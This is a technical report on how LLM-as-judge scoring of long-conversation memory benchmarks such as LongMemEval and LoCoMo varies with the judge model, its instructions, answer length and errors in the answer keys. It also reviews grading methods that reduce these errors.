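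Partial credit can also suit requests where each item is useful by itself. A user who wants to remember some restaurants that a friend recommended will benefit from an answer that names only three of them. But the rule should still count wrong additions against the answer, since an invented restaurant could waste the user's evening. Nugget recall ignores such additions, but item precision or explicit penalties can account for them.

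The main objection to partial credit is that it can reward weak answers. If every vague reply gets half a mark, a system could score 50% without giving any specific information. Using a separate label for vague replies, which scores zero, would avoid this if the judge applies it reliably. Partial credit also requires the judge to make more decisions, and the results from Shi and colleagues suggest that the hardest is distinguishing fully correct answers from partly correct ones.

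Researchers can publish the shares of fully right, partly right and wrong answers instead of a single score. These shares are 60%, 0% and 40% for system A, and 50%, 40% and 10% for system B. Readers can then decide how much a partly right answer is worth to them. Someone who needs complete answers would choose A, and someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers would choose B.

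## How much do scores depend on the judge model and its instructions?

Running the same judge again on the same answers changes very few marks. Switching to another judge model can change a system's score by several points, as can new instructions that alter how much evidence the judge requires. Rankings are more stable than scores, but systems with close scores often change order when the judge changes.

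### Repeating the same judge

Chanhnourack's audit of LongMemEval-S, revised in October 2026, tests each of these changes separately. It covers the retrieval part of Archivist, a memory product, which selects up to 16 chat sessions for each question. A language model reads the sessions and answers, and GPT-4o judges the answers using a slightly adapted version of LongMemEval's instructions.

With Claude Opus as the answering model, the system scored 479 out of 500 on its first run. Chanhnourack sent the same 500 answers to the same judge again that day, and the score was 478. The judge changed two answers from correct to incorrect and one from incorrect to correct.

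Three changes in 500 is a rate of 0.6%, but with a single repeat the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7%. If changes are equally likely in either direction, a rate of 0.6% gives the gap between two systems a standard deviation of about 1.7 marks, so the judge's inconsistency alone could produce a lead of about three marks. Archivist's one-mark lead over the published score of a rival system, Chronos (478), is therefore too small to show that Archivist is better.

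Generating the answers again causes more variation than judging them again. On a second run with Claude Opus, the system scored 475. Six questions lost their marks and two gained them, though some of those changes may have come from the judge. In another comparison, Grok-4.6 lost marks on 20 questions when Chanhnourack raised its reasoning effort and changed how it ran. Four of those 20 final answers were identical to the earlier ones, so only the judge's marks had changed.

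Chanhnourack, the audit's only author, also built Archivist and used all 500 questions during development, so the scores don't show how well it would do on new questions. The judge may also be less consistent on weaker systems, because they probably give more borderline answers than Archivist, which is right 95% of the time.

No independent person checked the marks, so when two marks conflict, the audit can't show which is right. Each judging run included control answers that were clearly correct or clearly wrong, usually 12 of each, and the judge passed these checks. This shows that the judge can handle easy cases, but not that it is right about the hard ones where the marks disagree.

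### Changing the instructions

Chanhnourack's instructions for knowledge-update questions kept two general sentences that LongMemEval's official version leaves out. One instructs the judge to accept equivalent answers, and the other instructs it to reject answers that contain only part of the required information.

To measure the effect, Chanhnourack took both Claude Opus runs' answers to 72 such questions and judged each answer three times under each version. In all three repetitions for both runs, the official version accepted 70 of the 72 answers and the adapted version accepted 69. The extra answer accepted by the official version was always to the same question.

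Under the adapted instructions, the judge initially rejected the first run's answer to that question, accepted it when Chanhnourack repeated the judging that day, and rejected it three times in a row about four weeks later. Under the official instructions, it accepted the answer three times in a row. Three identical marks on one day therefore don't prove that a judge is consistent, and random variation in the marks for a borderline answer can look like an effect of the instructions' wording.

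Instructions matter more when they change the standard of proof. In *MemoryDocDataSet*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a strict prompt and a lenient one. The strict prompt told it to reject anything the evidence did not unambiguously support. The lenient prompt told it to accept anything consistent with the evidence "under any reasonable reading".

The model accepted about 40% of the 1,000 question-answer pairs under the strict prompt and about 55% under the lenient one. It was checking the test's own questions and gold answers against the cited evidence, so these rates don't directly measure how a judge would grade a memory system's replies.

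Xie and colleagues also give a lenient acceptance rate of 67%, but this appears to be a simple average of the rates for three question types (96%, 61% and 44%). Three-quarters of the questions are of the type with the 44% rate. Weighting by the number of questions gives 52%, which is much closer to the 55% figure.

Judgments under the two prompts mostly agreed on which pairs had better support, but the lenient prompt had a lower threshold for accepting a pair. The median kappa between them was 0.63 across the test's 50 scenarios. With acceptance rates of 40% and 55%, kappa would be 0.71 if the lenient prompt accepted every pair that the strict one did.

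A 15-point difference would be large on a memory test and could reverse a ranking if one system gives more partial answers than another.

### Changing the judge model

Chanhnourack also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge two sets of answers that GPT-4o had marked. One came from the first Claude Opus run and the other from GPT-6.1 Sol, which had read the same retrieved sessions. The judges used the same instructions but reversed the order of the two systems:

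| Questions | Answering model | GPT-4o's marks | Sonnet 5.5's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | Claude Opus | 479 | 469 |
| All 500 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 474 | 471 |
| 470 answerable | Claude Opus | 452 | 449 |
| 470 answerable | GPT-6.1 Sol | 448 | 445 |
| 30 unanswerable | Claude Opus | 27 | 20 |
| 30 unanswerable | GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 26 |

On the answerable questions, Opus leads by four marks under both judges. The reversal comes entirely from the 30 questions that the system should decline to answer, where Sonnet 5.5 gave Opus seven fewer marks.

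Grades from another judge, GLM-5.3, suggest a reason. On unanswerable questions, it rejected five of Opus's replies that GPT-4o had accepted. In three of them, Opus had corrected the false premise and then answered anyway. For example, if someone who has never mentioned a violin asks how long they have owned one, a system might reply, "You haven't mentioned a violin, but you've had your guitar for five years." One judge could count this as declining the question and another as answering it. Chanhnourack doesn't say whether such replies also explain Sonnet 5.5's marks.

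Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 deducted more marks from Anthropic's Opus than from OpenAI's Sol, the opposite of what we might expect if judges favoured models from their own company. The two judges ran under different settings, so the choice of judge model may not explain the whole difference.

Changing the judge can also remove a score gap between two runs of the same system. GPT-4o gave the two Claude Opus runs 479 and 475 out of 500. GLM-5.3 gave both runs 472, although it agreed with GPT-4o on 493 of the 500 answers in each.

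Wang and colleagues compared four judges on a wider range of systems, also on LongMemEval-S. Their own system is MemLoc:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| MemGAS | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| MemSkill | 59.1% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| MemoryAgent | 42.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 39.8% |
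| Mem0 | 42.0% | 39.8% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| MemoryTree | 41.4% | 42.6% | 43.2% | 40.4% |

The top three systems keep their order under every judge, but the order of the bottom four changes. MemoryTree is last under GPT-4o and fourth under GPT-5, while Memory-R1 drops from fourth to sixth. MemSkill's unrounded GPT-4o score, 59.14%, doesn't match any whole number of answers out of 500. That score may come from a different run, so the change of judge may not explain why MemSkill scores three to five points lower under the other judges.

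*From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems that all used the model Qwen3.8-27B to write their answers. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4-mini then each judged the same saved answers. The overall order of the systems was the same under both judges on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval-S, with the paper's own system, BiDE-Mem, first.

GPT-5.4-mini gave every system a higher score than the other judge did, by about one to seven points. On LoCoMo, its scores were 2.8 points higher for MemoryBank and 7.2 points higher for Mem0. Because the gap varies by system, no fixed correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's.

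The leaders in individual categories were less stable. On LoCoMo's 282 multi-hop questions, EverMemOS led BiDE-Mem by 15 answers under Qwen but trailed it by five under GPT-5.4-mini. On LongMemEval-S's 30 preference questions, EverMemOS lost five marks and Mnemis gained six when the judge changed from Qwen to GPT-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed on individual questions, so the judges may have disagreed on many answers even though they ranked the systems in the same overall order.

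Scores on a scale also depend on the judge. Liu (2026), in *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, tested a method that replaces old parts of a conversation with short keyword bookmarks. The model can then use a tool to recall the full text. Four judges rated answers to 100 LoCoMo questions from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Bookmarks | Conversation cut to 60 turns | Keyword search |
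|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.23 | 2.11 | 1.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| GLM-5 | 1.84 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Bookmarks score highest with all four judges. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gives bookmarks 1.87, which is lower than the score DeepSeek-v3.2 gives either alternative. If two papers had each tested a different method with a different judge, the better method could easily have looked worse.

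Bookmarks had a modest lead. When Liu averaged the four judges' scores, the p-value was 0.017 for bookmarks against keyword search and 0.047 for bookmarks against the shortened conversation. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, so the judges broadly agreed on which answers were better.

In 2024, *Judging the Judges* found that LLM judges tended to be lenient on general questions. The newer comparisons don't support a simple rule about which judges are lenient. Sonnet 5.5 was stricter than GPT-4o in Chanhnourack's audit, and GPT-5.4-mini was more lenient than Qwen3.8-27B.

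### When the judge's question is vague

Judges can disagree much more when their instructions don't clearly define the standard. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who chatted with an AI diary companion over four months. It collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation or asked whether the companion remembered something. The judge had to say whether the reply showed "memory of the referenced topic", and was given no examples or detailed criteria.

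Sumida and colleagues gave the same instructions to two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4, which they call the strict and lenient judges. The strict judge graded 25.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies "yes", while the lenient judge graded 76.1% of the same replies "yes". For GPT-5.4's replies, the figures were 49.5% and 84.3%. GPT-5.4 therefore led GPT-4.1-mini by 24 percentage points under the strict judge and by 8 under the lenient one.

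A more specific question narrowed the gap between the judges from 51 percentage points to 16. When judging whether GPT-4.1-mini's reply showed knowledge of a particular fact, GPT-5.4-nano accepted 7.6% of replies and GPT-5.4 accepted 24.0%, which is still about three times as many.

People also struggled to answer the vague question consistently. In the first round, one annotator accepted 72.2% of the replies and the other accepted 22.5%, nearly the same gap as between the two models. Their kappa was only 0.19. Two new annotators then worked through three examples before marking 56 replies. They accepted 55.4% and 51.8%, and their kappa was 0.57.

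GPT-5.4-nano also accepted 51.8% of those 56 replies, the same share as the second new annotator. But its kappa with that annotator was only 0.21, which means they disagreed on about 22 replies. Its kappa with the first annotator was 0.43.

GPT-5.4-nano did better on the questions about particular facts. Over 316 marks, its agreement (kappa) with the two annotators was 0.62 and 0.65, close to the 0.70 between the annotators. GPT-5.5 later gave the same marks as GPT-5.4-nano on 94.6% of the 56 replies, so a newer model is not necessarily more lenient.

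LoCoMo and LongMemEval usually give the judge a short gold answer, which leaves it less room for interpretation. But the generous LoCoMo prompt, with its rule about topics, is closer to the vague question.

### Do longer answers score higher?

A long answer is more likely to include the gold answer, which may be enough for a judge that only checks whether the gold answer is present.

In Chanhnourack's comparison, the median answer was 522 characters for Claude Opus and 129 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Nearly half of Sol's replies were only an answer line. Opus's four-mark lead on answerable questions could reflect better answers or more text for the judge to match, and the audit doesn't correct for length. Longer replies may have lowered Opus's score on the unanswerable questions, because a reply that continues after declining to answer may give an answer anyway.

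Answer length is less likely to explain another result in the audit. GPT-6.1 Sol answered the LongMemEval-S questions once with up to ten sessions from a basic search and once with Archivist's full input, which added more sessions, an index of the evidence and extra instructions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full input raised its score from 454 to 474, although its median answer was slightly shorter, down from 142 characters to 129.

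Text around the answer can also affect word-overlap scores. On LoCoMo, Chanhnourack compared a basic input with the full Archivist package, using Grok as the answering model. When scoring covered the whole reply, the package led by 2.0 token F1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 2.5). When it covered only the final answer line, the difference was −0.04 points (interval −1.2 to 1.2). In a second run, the package led by 0.7 points on the whole reply but trailed by 0.7 on the final answer line.

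The package had apparently changed the text around the answers without improving the answers. This doesn't show that length was responsible, and an LLM judge might react differently.

### When does a ranking survive a change of judge?

The comparisons include leads that survived and leads that didn't. In this table, a negative number means the order reversed:

| Comparison | Questions | Lead under the first judge (points) | Lead under the other judges (points) |
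|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc over MemGAS | 500 | 8.2 | 8.6 to 10.0 |
| Archivist's full input over basic search | 500 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| BiDE-Mem over Mnemis, LoCoMo | 1,540 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus over GPT-6.1 Sol | 500 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Memory-R1 over MemoryTree | 500 | 4.2 | −1.4, −1.4 and 0.8 |
| EverMemOS over BiDE-Mem, LoCoMo multi-hop | 282 | 5.3 | −1.8 |

The size of a lead isn't enough to predict whether it survives, since a two-point lead did while leads of four and five points did not. The number of questions that only one of the two systems got right also matters. An exact McNemar test uses only those questions and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly.

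Archivist's full input and the basic search received different marks on only 26 questions, and the full input did better on 23 of them (p < 0.001). With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the marks differed on 31 questions, and the full input did better on 24 (p = 0.003). Splits this uneven would be very unlikely if the two performed equally well.

Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol differed on 25 questions, with Opus winning 15 and Sol 10. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 42% of the time. One system would need to win at least 18 of the 25, a lead of 11 marks, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

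Under GPT-4o, Memory-R1 led MemoryTree by 21 marks, slightly more than the 20 for Archivist's full input, but Memory-R1 and MemoryTree both got most questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 246 questions, and chance alone would give the lead a standard deviation of about 16 marks. Their errors probably overlap, which would lower the standard deviation, but Wang and colleagues don't give the question-by-question results needed to check.

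A system's lead can also remain when the judge changes and still be due to chance. All the judges grade the same answers to the same questions, so a system that happened to get questions it handles well will score well with each of them. Using several judges tests whether the lead depends on the judge, but not whether it would hold on new questions.

If a system's lead comes mostly from one category, such as preferences or unanswerable questions, a judge that grades that category differently can reverse it. Disputed gold answers, such as the $720 workshop total, can also decide a close comparison.

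Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. OMEGA, another memory system, has a published LongMemEval score of 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for Chronos, but OMEGA's figure is an average of its category scores. According to Chanhnourack, OMEGA answered 466 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.2%, compared with 478 for Chronos. Averaging by category makes this 12-answer difference look smaller, and the difference itself is uncertain because OMEGA's judge was GPT-4.1 and Chronos had a different one.

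The two versions of Mem0 differ by 1.5 points on LoCoMo. Changing the judge shifted the gap between Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol by 1.4 points, and the gap between Memory-R1 and MemoryTree by as much as 5.6. A difference like Mem0's is therefore too small to interpret without the marks for each question and a second judge.

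## What happens when the reference answer itself is wrong?

If a gold answer is wrong, a judge can compare it with the system's reply perfectly and still give the wrong mark. A better judge model won't fix this if it is given only the question, the gold answer and the reply.

The effect on the score depends on what the system answered. For a judge that follows the key exactly, the possible outcomes are:

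| Gold answer | System's answer, checked against the conversation | Judge's mark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | None |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | One mark too low |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same mistake as the gold answer | Correct | One mark too high |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different mistake | Wrong | None |

A judging error reverses the mark in any of these rows. For example, if the gold answer is wrong and the judge mistakenly accepts a right answer that conflicts with it, the two errors cancel out and the system gets the correct mark.

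### The 99 faulty answers in LoCoMo

penfieldlabs audited the gold answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 commonly used questions and found 99 errors that could change a score, or 6.4%. They compare this with the average of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues found across ten major machine-learning benchmarks in 2021.

Some gold answers contain facts that no system could infer from its input. One identifies a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only calls it "this beauty" and the image caption is "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in the text that annotators used to search for a stock photo, and memory systems never receive that text.

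Another 24 questions credit a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that tracks who said what will contradict the answer key on these questions, while one that ignores the speakers may match it. The scores of the two versions of Mem0 also differ by about 24 marks.

Other gold answers get the date arithmetic wrong. In one example, a speaker says on a Thursday that something happened "last Saturday", but the gold answer gives the Sunday. This appears to be the question about Melanie's charity race, whose gold answer is "The Sunday before 25 May 2023". Since 25 May was a Thursday, the race was on 20 May, and the gold answer is a day late.

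### Can a system score above 93.6%?

penfieldlabs put the highest possible score for a perfect system at about 93.6%:

(1,540 − 99) / 1,540 = 1,441 / 1,540 = 93.6%

This assumes that the judge accepts every right answer to the 1,441 sound questions and rejects every right answer to the other 99. A generous judge won't reject them all. If it accepts a share g of the right answers that conflict with the key, the ceiling becomes

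93.6% + 6.4% × g.

A right answer that conflicts with the key looks to the judge like an answer with a specific error. When penfieldlabs tested its judge with deliberately wrong answers, it accepted about 11% of those with specific errors. If it accepted right answers that conflict with the key at the same rate, the ceiling would rise to 94.3%. It accepted 63% of vague answers, and at that rate the ceiling would be 97.6%. On the Ferrari question, for example, "a red sports car" is the best answer any system can give, and a lenient judge may well accept it.

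A system can also score above 93.6% by making the same mistakes as the answer key, for example by miscounting the days and answering "Sunday". If the audit is right, a system that scores 95% on LoCoMo must get at least 22 of its 1,463 marks from faulty questions.

Errors in the answer key account for a growing share of a system's lost marks as the system improves. Suppose the judge follows the key exactly and no wrong answer happens to match a faulty gold answer. If a system is right 70% of the time, the judge will reject about 531 of its answers, and 69 of those (13%) will be right. For a system that is right 95% of the time, 94 of the 171 rejected answers (55%) will be right. A developer studying that system's failures would spend more than half the time on answers that need no fixing.

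Wrong reference answers affect comparisons between systems less than they affect individual scores, since two systems that both answer a faulty question correctly lose the same mark. The gap changes only when one system matches the reference answer and the other doesn't. A 6.4% error rate could therefore shift the gap by at most 6.4 points, and the usual shift is probably much smaller, though penfieldlabs argue that this error rate makes small score differences uninterpretable.

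### A second count, and some missing answers

Yu and colleagues' annotators found 19 faulty gold answers among 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%) while checking their judge's marks. At penfieldlabs' rate, there would be about 20. The errors were also similar: wrong subjects, wrong dates and claims about time that the conversation didn't support.

Neither source compares its list of faulty answers with the other's, so the two audits may not agree on which answers are faulty. Yu and colleagues' annotators opened the conversation only when they were in doubt, so they could have missed a faulty gold answer if several systems happened to give the same answer.

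Some complaints are harder to settle. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which presents a memory system for small devices, disputes the gold answer to a question about what John's degree might be in, "Political science, Public administration, Public affairs". The system answered "Mechanical Engineering", and the paper argues there was a clear case for it. Another question asks which personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has. The gold answer is "Thoughtful, authentic, driven", but the paper points out that other sessions support "Inspiring, strong, passionate". This gold answer is incomplete rather than wrong, and a longer list of acceptable traits would fix it.

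According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions have an empty gold answer because the system should refuse to answer them. A matching function in Mem0's code treats every reply to such a question as wrong, so a correct refusal scores no better than an invented answer. This is one reason so many papers use only the other 1,540 questions. The empty answers are harmless if the scoring method checks for a refusal instead, as *Locomo-Plus* does.

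### LongMemEval's "15 weeks"

One LongMemEval question asks how long after recovering from the flu the user went on their tenth outdoor jog. The gold answer is 15 weeks. Vectorize publishes its system's working, which puts the recovery on 19 January 2023 and the jog on 10 April. That leaves 12 days in January, 28 in February, 31 in March and 10 in April:

12 + 28 + 31 + 10 = 81 days, or 11 weeks and 4 days.

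The system gave this answer, and the judge rejected it because it didn't match the gold answer of 15 weeks. LongMemEval's off-by-one tolerance would not help, since it covers only 14 to 16 weeks. The gold answer would be exactly right only if the user had recovered on 26 December.

Chanhnourack also lists this item as a clear error in the key. Claude Opus and Grok-4.6 were both marked wrong on it in each of their two runs. When several good systems fail the same question, the key is worth checking, although the systems could also have made the same mistake.

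Correcting this one gold answer would raise Claude Opus's two scores from 479 and 475 to 480 and 476. Chanhnourack found one clear error and seven debatable cases, but checked only the questions that Grok-4.6 had failed. Claude Opus failed at least 12 others, whose gold answers Chanhnourack did not check. LongMemEval's answer key is probably more accurate than LoCoMo's, but nobody seems to have published an audit of all 500 answers.

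The gold answer of 0.5 hours may also be wrong for the question "How many hours of jogging and yoga did I do last week?" Vectorize's system found a 30-minute jog on Saturday 20 May, but took "last week" to mean 22–28 May and found no completed sessions in that period. If its dates are right, no ordinary reading of "last week" includes the jog. This was also one of the three questions on which GPT-4o changed its mark when Chanhnourack had it judge the same answers again.

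### Two humans against the judge

On the charity race question, the *Locomo-Plus* judge accepted "Saturday", while two human annotators marked it wrong because it didn't match the gold answer. The judge had the relevant line of dialogue and also flagged the gold answer as inconsistent with it.

The paper presents this as further evidence that the judge is reliable, but it is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how many of the other disagreements came from faulty gold answers. Some of those disagreements may have been judging errors.

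The case also makes the agreement between the two human annotators weaker evidence that their grades are right. They agreed with each other more than with the judge, but both relied on the same gold answers, so a wrong gold answer could lead even careful annotators to the same wrong grade.

### Should a grader follow the key or the conversation?

The main argument for grading by the conversation instead of the reference answer is that the test is meant to measure memory. Melanie said Saturday, so a system that remembers this should get the mark. *Locomo-Plus* also argues that checking an answer is much easier than producing one. That is true for the charity race, where the judge can check the date with only one sentence from the conversation and a calendar.

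It is less true when the evidence is spread over many sessions. To overrule a gold answer on how much a user spent in four months, the judge has to find every payment and decide which ones count. The system faced the same task, and the judge may make the same mistake. People can get this wrong too, as Chanhnourack did at first with the $720 workshop total.

The evidence supplied to the judge can be faulty too. *RealCompanion* (2026) includes 3,312 written questions about long real-world conversations. A separate AI model audited them and found content defects in 51.3%. For some questions, none of the passages cited as evidence supported the answer. A judge that relied on those passages could reject a correct gold answer.

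Following the key also keeps scores comparable. If each judge can overrule gold answers, two papers that use different judges effectively use different keys. With a fixed key, every system loses the same marks to the same errors, and researchers can recalculate old scores once someone corrects the key.

For the main score, the arguments for grading against the key are stronger, provided that someone also checks the key for errors. A judge that sees the conversation can flag where the key conflicts with it, and people can then check these conflicts and apply any confirmed correction to every system. Chanhnourack does part of this by leaving the original marks unchanged and separately reporting what the scores would be with the "15 weeks" answer corrected. Yu and colleagues keep the 19 faulty questions in their scores but leave them out when they analyse why systems failed.

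### What human labels measure

Studies of LLM judges usually treat human labels as the truth, but those labels depend on whether the humans followed the key or the conversation. The reply that Melanie ran on Saturday shows the difference:

| | Humans follow the key | Humans follow the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts "Saturday" | False acceptance | Agreement |
| Judge rejects "Saturday" | Agreement | False rejection |

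The *EvalMem* annotators couldn't see the conversation, so they couldn't tell when a reference answer was wrong. A judge could agree with such annotators on every answer and still misgrade systems on up to 6% of LoCoMo questions.

That is a large share compared with the disagreements in the published checks, which ranged from about 3% to 8% of answers. In Yu and colleagues' LoCoMo audit, 12 systems answered each question, so the 19 faulty questions account for 228 of the 3,768 marks. The annotators accepted about two-thirds of all replies. If they followed the conversation on these 19 questions and accepted the same share, while the judge followed the answer key and rejected every reply they accepted, the faulty key would explain about 150 of the judge's 293 false rejections, or about half. The true number could be much lower, because the paper doesn't specify which standard the annotators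 used for these questions.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking annotators separately whether the reply matches the gold answer, which tests the judge, and whether the conversation supports the reply, which tests the gold answer itself.

### Are there corrected versions?

LongMemEval has an official cleaned version, but the cleaning mainly changed the chat histories. In September 2025, Wu and colleagues revised the history sessions to stop them from interfering with the correct answers, and the dataset's Hugging Face page describes the removal of noisy sessions as the main difference. Chanhnourack used the cleaned file and still found the "15 weeks" error.

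The cleaned version is now the official download, and the testing toolkit EvalScope also uses it. Papers don't always specify which version they used, so two published scores may differ partly because the data differ. Hugging Face's *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval* is a separate file, used in the study *Context Rot*, that removes ambiguous questions instead of correcting their answers. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) is a new test of what AI agents remember from earlier tasks, so it doesn't correct the original answer key either.

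LoCoMo doesn't seem to have an official corrected key. penfieldlabs published all 99 errors along with their scripts, so other researchers could check the list and rescore their systems, but recent papers still use the original questions. *RecMem* (2026) uses all 1,540, for example, and *Locomo-Plus* includes them unchanged alongside its new ones. In a later post, *Proposal*, Penfield calls for a new benchmark instead.

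New tests can avoid some of these errors by starting with the answers. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) generates a timeline of facts before any dialogue exists. An LLM then writes the chats and emails, and a separate check confirms that every planned fact appears in them. The gold answers come directly from the timeline.

That check has to come after the last edit. In *RealCompanion*, a late rewrite of the source text changed some facts, but the existing questions kept the old ones. A question might ask about a Tuesday, for example, but cite a message about a Wednesday. After the researchers repaired the questions, a keyword search found 48% of the relevant passages among its top five results, up from 36%. Results for the other methods, such as picking the most recent passages, barely changed, so the faulty questions had mainly hurt keyword search.

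## Which grading methods reduce these errors?

Several methods reduce particular errors, but none handles all of them, and few have been tested directly on long conversations. Fixed rules suit dates and numbers, while showing the judge the dialogue should help with relative time expressions. A sample of human labels can correct a system's overall score, but not its individual marks.

### Fixed rules first, then a judge

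A program can grade simple answers and leave only the rest to the LLM judge. *Time is Not a Label* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on DMR-MSC, a set of 500 questions about multi-session chats. The program converts the gold answer and the reply to lower case, standardizes their spacing, and marks the reply correct if it contains the gold answer. Otherwise, GPT-5.2 grades the reply using a version of the generous prompt.

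The first stage should prevent some false rejections, because the program ignores any cautious remarks around a correct answer. But it also accepts any wrong reply that contains the gold answer. On LongMemEval's museum question, "15 months" would pass because it contains "5 months". The program also never rejects a reply, so "8 May" still goes to the generous judge when the gold answer is "7 May".

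A safer program would convert both answers to a standard date or number and compare the values, allowing for any acceptable range in the gold answer. It would accept matches, reject clear mismatches and send the judge only the replies it couldn't convert.

Li and colleagues also regraded their saved answers with a stricter prompt, which requires the reply to state the gold fact and rejects unresolved alternatives such as "May or June". They report that the two prompts agreed on 98.8% of 500 answers. That figure seems to cover only the paper's own system, RoMem, which lost six marks under the stricter prompt. LiCoMemory lost 33, so the prompts agreed on at most 93.4% of its answers. The systems ranked in the same order under both prompts, but the comparison doesn't show which prompt was closer to human grading.

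For MultiTQ, a set of questions about dated political events, Li and colleagues grade replies with rules alone. Their program tries seven tests in turn and accepts the reply at the first match. One test recognises "January 2013" and "2013-01" as the same month. Others are very loose and accept a reply if one answer contains the other, or if the two share more than half their words. The word test would accept "8 May 2023" when the correct answer is "7 May 2023", and that reply also gets a high token F1. Rules give the same reply the same mark every time, but they can be as lenient as a generous LLM judge.

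### A faulty date matcher

Rule-based grading can also fail completely. AutoMem's *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* describes two errors that Jack Arturo, a memory system's developer, found in the program that scored the system's LoCoMo answers. The program compared dates in the question with dates in the stored memories, but a question such as "When did Melanie paint a sunrise?" contains no date. The program should have checked the dates in the answers.

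Arturo's repair of the faulty matcher raised the score on temporal questions from 22.2% to 92.06% (58 of 63), without any change to the memory system. If the first score came from the same 63 questions, the system had lost 44 marks because of the matcher.

The second bug raised scores instead. LoCoMo's adversarial questions mostly have no gold answer, so the program searched each reply for an empty string. Every text contains an empty string, so the system scored 100%. Arturo now uses GPT-4o to grade these questions or leaves them out.

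Arturo found both bugs by rereading the scoring code. The post reports no human check of the repaired matcher, so the new temporal score could also be wrong.

### Small yes-or-no questions

A judge can answer several narrow questions instead of giving one overall verdict, and a program can calculate the score from the answers. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) uses this method for TIDE, a test about changes in Bangladesh's customs rules. TIDE was not built for dialogue, but its approach to dates could also work in long-conversation tests.

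A program first lists the dates in the gold answer. For each one, the judge decides whether the reply gives that date precisely enough, and copies the words that express it. It then decides whether the reply contains a conflicting date and whether everything apart from the dates is right. If the gold answer has one date, the program scores the reply as follows:

- 0 if the date is wrong or missing
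- 0.5 if the date is right but the rest is wrong
- 1 if both are right

If the gold answer has n dates and the reply gives m of them, the reply scores 0.5 × m/n for the dates. It gets another 0.5 only if all the dates match and the rest of the answer is right, so a reply with a conflicting date gets no credit for the rest.

Suppose the gold answer is that Anna moved to Leeds on 12 March. "Leeds, on 13 March" scores 0 because the date is wrong, even if the judge rates the answer as close enough overall. "York, on 12 March" scores 0.5, and readers can see from the stored answers that the place was wrong.

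The required precision also depends on the question. In TIDE's questions about relative time, an answer needs a full date if the offset is up to three months, but the year is enough for an offset like "six years later". A similar rule, set before grading starts, would determine whether a judge should accept "December" when the correct answer is "20 December".

The date check doesn't help with durations such as "18 days", which aren't calendar dates, so the judge has to assess them along with the rest of the answer. A wrong date in the answer key also matters more with this check, because a correct reply automatically scores 0.

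TIDE uses three judges, which agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.83 to 0.86. Two customs experts then reviewed the grading and gave it an average of 94.21 points out of 100. Sobhani and colleagues call this 94.21% agreement, but half the points were for the quality of the judges' reasoning and explanations, and the experts could see the judges' decisions when rating them. Neither result shows that narrow questions work better than a single verdict. Testing that would require grading the same answers both ways.

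Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, apply yes-or-no questions to dialogue. Their test, Memora, simulates a user's chats with an assistant over a week, a month or three months. Some of the judge's questions ask whether the reply includes current information, and others ask whether it leaves out information that no longer applies. The score is

max(0, P − λ(1 − A)),

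where P is the share of current items that the reply includes, A is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all the criteria that concern outdated items.

In one of the paper's examples, a user adds three tasks to a to-do list and later removes two. If a system lists all three, P is 1, A is 0 and λ is 2/3, so it scores 1/3. A judge that checked only for the remaining task would give that answer full marks.

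This penalty changes rankings. On the month-long chats, the memory system Nemori scored 105.4 out of 300 for including current information, behind MemoryOS (112.8) and A-Mem (112.0). With the penalty, Nemori scored 90.0, ahead of MemoryOS (84.4) and A-Mem (82.5). The method needs a list of outdated facts, which Memora has because its simulator records every change. LoCoMo has no such record, so someone would have to compile the list.

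### Majority votes

Three judges answer each of Memora's yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides. The judges are GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from different companies and may therefore make different mistakes. To check the votes, Uddin and colleagues had three people label 100 decisions, 25 for each voting pattern:

| Judges' votes | Average agreement with the human labels |
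|---|---|
| Three yes | 96.0% |
| Two yes, one no | 82.7% |
| One yes, two no | 82.7% |
| Three no | 92.0% |

Agreement averages 88.3%, but half of this sample is split votes, which are much rarer in the test. If one vote in ten were split, and unanimous votes were evenly divided between yes and no, agreement would be about 93%.

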